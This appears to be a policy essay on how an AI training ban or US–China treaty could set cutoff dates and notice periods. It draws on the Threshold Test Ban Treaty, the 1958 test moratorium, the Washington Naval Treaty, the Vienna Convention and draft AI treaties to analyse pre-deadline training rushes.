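A complete set of reports would show where each laboratory kept its chips and when it expected to finish its next model. That information would be valuable to anyone who wanted to steal a model, sabotage a data center or learn a competitor's plans. Governments have lost secrets of similar importance. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had stolen background investigation records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency.

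The safest precaution against theft is for the government to collect less information. It can identify existing models from fingerprints without holding the weights, and it needs to know a training run's total FLOP but not its design. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy request the weights, and storing copies from every major laboratory in one place would create a very attractive target for thieves. Inspectors could instead test models at the laboratories. The agency could also keep chip locations and training plans in separate systems, so that one theft would not reveal both.

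Deciding whether competitors should see each other's training totals is harder. As in the earlier game, seeing them could make laboratories less afraid of being left behind, so the government could publish each laboratory's total every month. But a jump in one laboratory's total would alarm the rest, and they might respond before inspectors had found out whether it broke any rule. Publishing totals only after inspectors had checked them would reduce false alarms, but laboratories would have to guess about each other's training for several weeks. With a notice period of six months or less, a rival may be able to start and finish a run in that time.

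## What changes when the ban is a treaty between rivals?

American law can't stop a foreign laboratory from training, so some supporters of a halt want a treaty, usually one led by the United States and China. A treaty could restrain laboratories in both countries, but it would probably also give them more warning than a domestic ban would. Governments have to negotiate and sign a treaty, then ratify it, or formally accept it. In the United States, ratification normally requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A treaty usually takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it.

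| Treaty | Signed | Entered into force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | February 1922 | August 1923 | 18 months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | December 1990 | 16 years |
| START I (nuclear missiles and bombers) | July 1991 | December 1994 | More than 3 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years |

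Negotiating the treaty can also take years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I on and off for nine years. They agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty quickly, partly because it left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect from abroad.

An 18-month gap would be long enough for a very large rush. By the earlier estimate, if OpenAI had moved half of its late-2025 research chips to final training, it could have added about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, about 13 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

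Each government would also worry about what the other was doing, because a side that held back alone during ratification could lose its lead before the treaty began. Scher and colleagues estimate in the draft treaty from MIRI's governance team that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A government might also want its laboratories to start large training runs so that it has something to give up in the negotiations.

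A cutoff date set in the past is also harder for rivals to agree on. Congress can impose one on American laboratories over their objections, but a treaty needs the consent of the country that would lose the most models. The country that is behind may refuse too if the date preserves its rival's lead.

### Nuclear tests before the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent, because it limited the size of an activity from a date both sides knew well in advance. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations left the number blank in the text for President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to settle at their summit. The two leaders signed the treaty on 3 July 1974, with the limit due to start on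 31 March 1976. Weapons designers therefore had almost 21 months to finish testing anything larger.

American designers used the time to test weapons. The next table counts the tests listed in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2000), including joint tests with Britain. The official list gives most yields only as ranges, so "large" here means roughly 200 kilotons or more.

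| Period | All American tests | Large tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 24 | 1 |
| 1972 | 27 | 0 |
| 1973 | 24 | 1 |
| 1974 | 23 | 0 |
| 1975 | 22 | 5 |
| 1 January to 31 March 1976 | 10 | 7 |
| Rest of 1976 | 11 | 0 |

The United States carried out seven large tests in the first eleven weeks of 1976, as many as in the six years from 1969 to 1974. The last two took place on 17 March, two weeks before the deadline. The number of tests above the new limit may be higher, because the list gives some yields only as 20 to 200 kilotons.

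Some of these tests might have happened anyway, since American laboratories were developing new missile warheads above 150 kilotons at the time. But that doesn't explain why so many took place in the last few weeks. At the 1969–1974 rate, there would have been about two large tests between the signing and the deadline, but there were twelve. The ten extra tests equal more than eight years of large testing at the earlier rate, so the limit had to last that long to offset the rush, and it did.

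The total number of tests hardly changed, however, so counting them would not have revealed the rush. The United States made its tests larger instead of running more of them, much as a laboratory could use its usual amount of computation to train one enormous model.

The rush also came late, and the United States carried out no large tests for ten months after the signing. This may be because large tests take a long time to prepare, but the delay also fits the earlier argument that people who are sure of a deadline have little reason to act long before it.

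It is unclear whether the Soviet Union also rushed. Both countries had carried out many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade, according to a May 1976 White House paper, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. The Soviet Union set off very large explosions on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in 1974 and 1975. It had also done so in 1973, before the summit, so the later explosions alone don't show that the deadline made a difference.

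Two rivals can follow a limit long before it legally binds them. Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but each announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American list, which runs to 1992, includes no test after the deadline with a listed yield above 150 kilotons.

They could do so partly because large explosions are hard to hide. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976), an American fact sheet, noted that both countries could use their own instruments to tell an explosion of that size from an earthquake. Measuring the exact yield was harder, and the two countries agreed on stricter checks only in 1990. No instrument can detect a training run from another continent in this way, so an informal promise to observe an AI limit would be much harder to trust.

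### The 1958 moratorium

An earlier pause in nuclear testing produced a rush of tests before it began. In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing on 31 October if the Soviet Union stopped too. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, compared with 32 tests in all of 1957. About half of the 37 were safety experiments, which checked that a weapon would not explode by accident.

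The U.S. Department of Energy lists 77 American nuclear tests for 1958 and none for the next two years. The year's total overstates the rush, because the Navy and the weapons laboratories had planned a large series in the Pacific before Eisenhower's announcement. The Soviet Union also tested heavily that October. It set off two more explosions in early November, after the Americans had stopped, but Eisenhower kept to the moratorium.

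The nuclear testing moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a very large series of tests. The United States resumed two weeks later and carried out 98 tests in 1962, two of them with Britain. It averaged 37 tests a year from 1958 to 1962, more than it carried out in 1957, even though it had stopped testing for almost three of those five years. The tension over Berlin in 1961 may explain much of the later surge. Still, a temporary halt between rivals can have a rush before it and another after it, and a government that expects the second rush has more reason to join the first.

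### Battleships and the Mutsu

The Washington Naval Treaty had to deal with warships that were already under construction. In the summer of 1921 the United States invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a conference on limiting their navies. When it opened on 12 November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building battleships and scrap most of those under construction. He named the ships, including 15 unfinished American ones. The treaty was signed twelve weeks later, which was too little time for any navy to finish a battleship in response to his list.

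Hughes's list also included the Mutsu, a Japanese battleship that he counted as unfinished. Japan replied that the ship had entered service on 24 October, 19 days before the conference, and that schoolchildren had donated money to build it. American and British officials doubted that it was complete. The date looks suspiciously convenient, although Japan had launched the ship in 1920 and would have finished it around then anyway.

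After a dispute over whether the Mutsu was finished, Japan kept it and gave up an older ship instead. To restore the balance, the treaty let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones, while both scrapped older ships.

An AI treaty could easily run into the same problem. If China claimed it had finished a model by the cutoff date and the United States disagreed, the simplest way to save the treaty might be to let each side keep an extra model. If the two sides exchanged fingerprints of their model weights on the day talks began, they could later prove which files had existed then, but not which ones their owners had considered finished.

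The treaty also let countries turn some unfinished warships into aircraft carriers, so they did not lose everything they had spent. The United States converted two, the Lexington and the Saratoga. A half-trained model works without conversion, so negotiators who wanted to treat unfinished models like unfinished battleships would have to require laboratories to delete every saved copy.

The United States stopped work on the condemned ships two days after signing, 18 months before the treaty entered into force. The risk was small because a battleship took years to build and rivals would have noticed if Japan had kept building. A laboratory could finish a large AI model in a fraction of that time.

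### What the law requires before a treaty enters into force

Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, countries that have signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose." This obligation ends if a country makes clear that it doesn't intend to join. China and Russia are parties to the convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

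This duty is much weaker than a duty to obey the treaty early. The American tests of early 1976 probably did not breach it, because the treaty set the date its limit began. Suppose two countries sign a treaty that caps training at 10^24 FLOP once it enters into force and exempts existing models. If a government laboratory trains a model the size of Grok 4 a month after signing, before the cap applies, its government can argue that the treaty allows this. Building a superintelligence in that period would be different, since there would be little left for the treaty to prevent.

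Most frontier laboratories are also private companies, and Article 18 applies to countries. A government that fails to stop a company from training has arguably not acted. An American court would be unlikely to halt a training run under Article 18 unless Congress passed a law.

Courts have occasionally enforced the principle against a government. In December 1993 the European Union imposed a 4.9% duty on gearboxes from a General Motors factory in Austria, days before a free-trade agreement forbidding such duties took effect. In *Opel Austria v Council* (1997), an EU court annulled the duty, partly because the EU had already approved the agreement and had to act in good faith. But unlike a training run that ended before a treaty took effect, the duty contradicted a specific promise and would have continued after the agreement began.

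Negotiators could make Article 18 more useful by stating in the treaty that any training above the threshold after signature would defeat the treaty's purpose. They could also require each government to prevent such training by companies under its control. A country could still escape this obligation by announcing that it would not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, but its rivals would at least know that it no longer intended to join.

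Article 25 of the same convention is a stronger tool, which lets countries agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Provisional rules can last for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of world trade rules after the Second World War, applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s.

Provisional rules can also have serious legal consequences. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. Arbitrators ruled that the treaty still applied provisionally, and in 2014 they ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia has fought the award ever since.

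An AI treaty could use provisional application, under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, to cap training from the day of signature and leave inspections for later. But unless the treaty provides otherwise, a country can end provisional application by notifying the others that it won't join, so it could withdraw just before starting a large run. A government also needs authority under its own law to stop private companies. An American president who lacked it would have to ask Congress for a domestic standstill first.

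### What the draft AI treaties provide

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a much lower limit than the Sanders–Casar bill's and about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The exemption for existing models allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training and covers any AI "created before this Agreement entered into force", so the cutoff is effectively the date the agreement enters into force.

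That is the latest and most tempting cutoff a treaty could have. A laboratory could train throughout the negotiations and ratification debates, then keep a model hundreds of times larger than anything a newcomer could legally make, which would earn it an enormous scarcity rent.

Scher and colleagues would spare existing models because many developers have already published the weights, and nobody could stop people from using them. This is right about published models, but it doesn't justify exempting one that a company trains in secret a month before the treaty begins. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments must halt training before anyone produces a dangerous system, because otherwise they would have to control its use as well as further training. A rush before entry into force could produce such a system.

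The draft is stricter about training runs already under way. If a country discovers a run above the limits, it must report and halt it, and the run can resume only if the treaty's technical body approves. A laboratory might argue that its half-trained model already existed when the treaty began and that finishing it counts as permitted further training. It would gain very little, since 100,000 H100s would use up the 10^23 FLOP allowance in about 42 minutes.

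Once the treaty took effect, countries would have 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into monitored sites. The training limits would apply during those months, but inspectors would not yet know where all the chips were. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in 120 days, four times the limit.

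They also consider registering the largest clusters within 10 days and those above 10,000 chips within the next 30. This would quickly cover the sites most useful for a rush, but they note that a staged deadline might give countries more opportunities to hide smaller clusters.

Once the treaty is in force, its director-general could tighten the training limits immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States or China could veto it. This power would help if a sudden discovery made small training runs more dangerous, but it would come too late to stop a rush to train models before the treaty takes effect.

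Scher and colleagues recognize that no government is ready to sign the full agreement, so they propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building measures between countries. Early transparency would let each side see whether the other was rushing. But if each stage came with notice of a stricter one, laboratories would have years of warning, so the early stages would need a limit on training as well as an exchange of information.

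*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both treaties contain precedents for dealing with a rush.

Countries first signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, but it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A country that rushed to test a bomb while diplomats were finishing the text could not have gained that status. All five countries that qualified had tested their first bomb by 1964, so none of them lost anything by accepting the date. An AI treaty could also set a cutoff date in the past, by which both the United States and China already had models they were content to keep.

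The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to declare and destroy their existing weapons, including any made in the four years between the treaty's signing and its entry into force. A country that planned to comply therefore had no reason to produce more during that period. The same rule could work for AI models that only their developers hold, but a laboratory that feared having to destroy its model could publish the weights before the treaty took effect.
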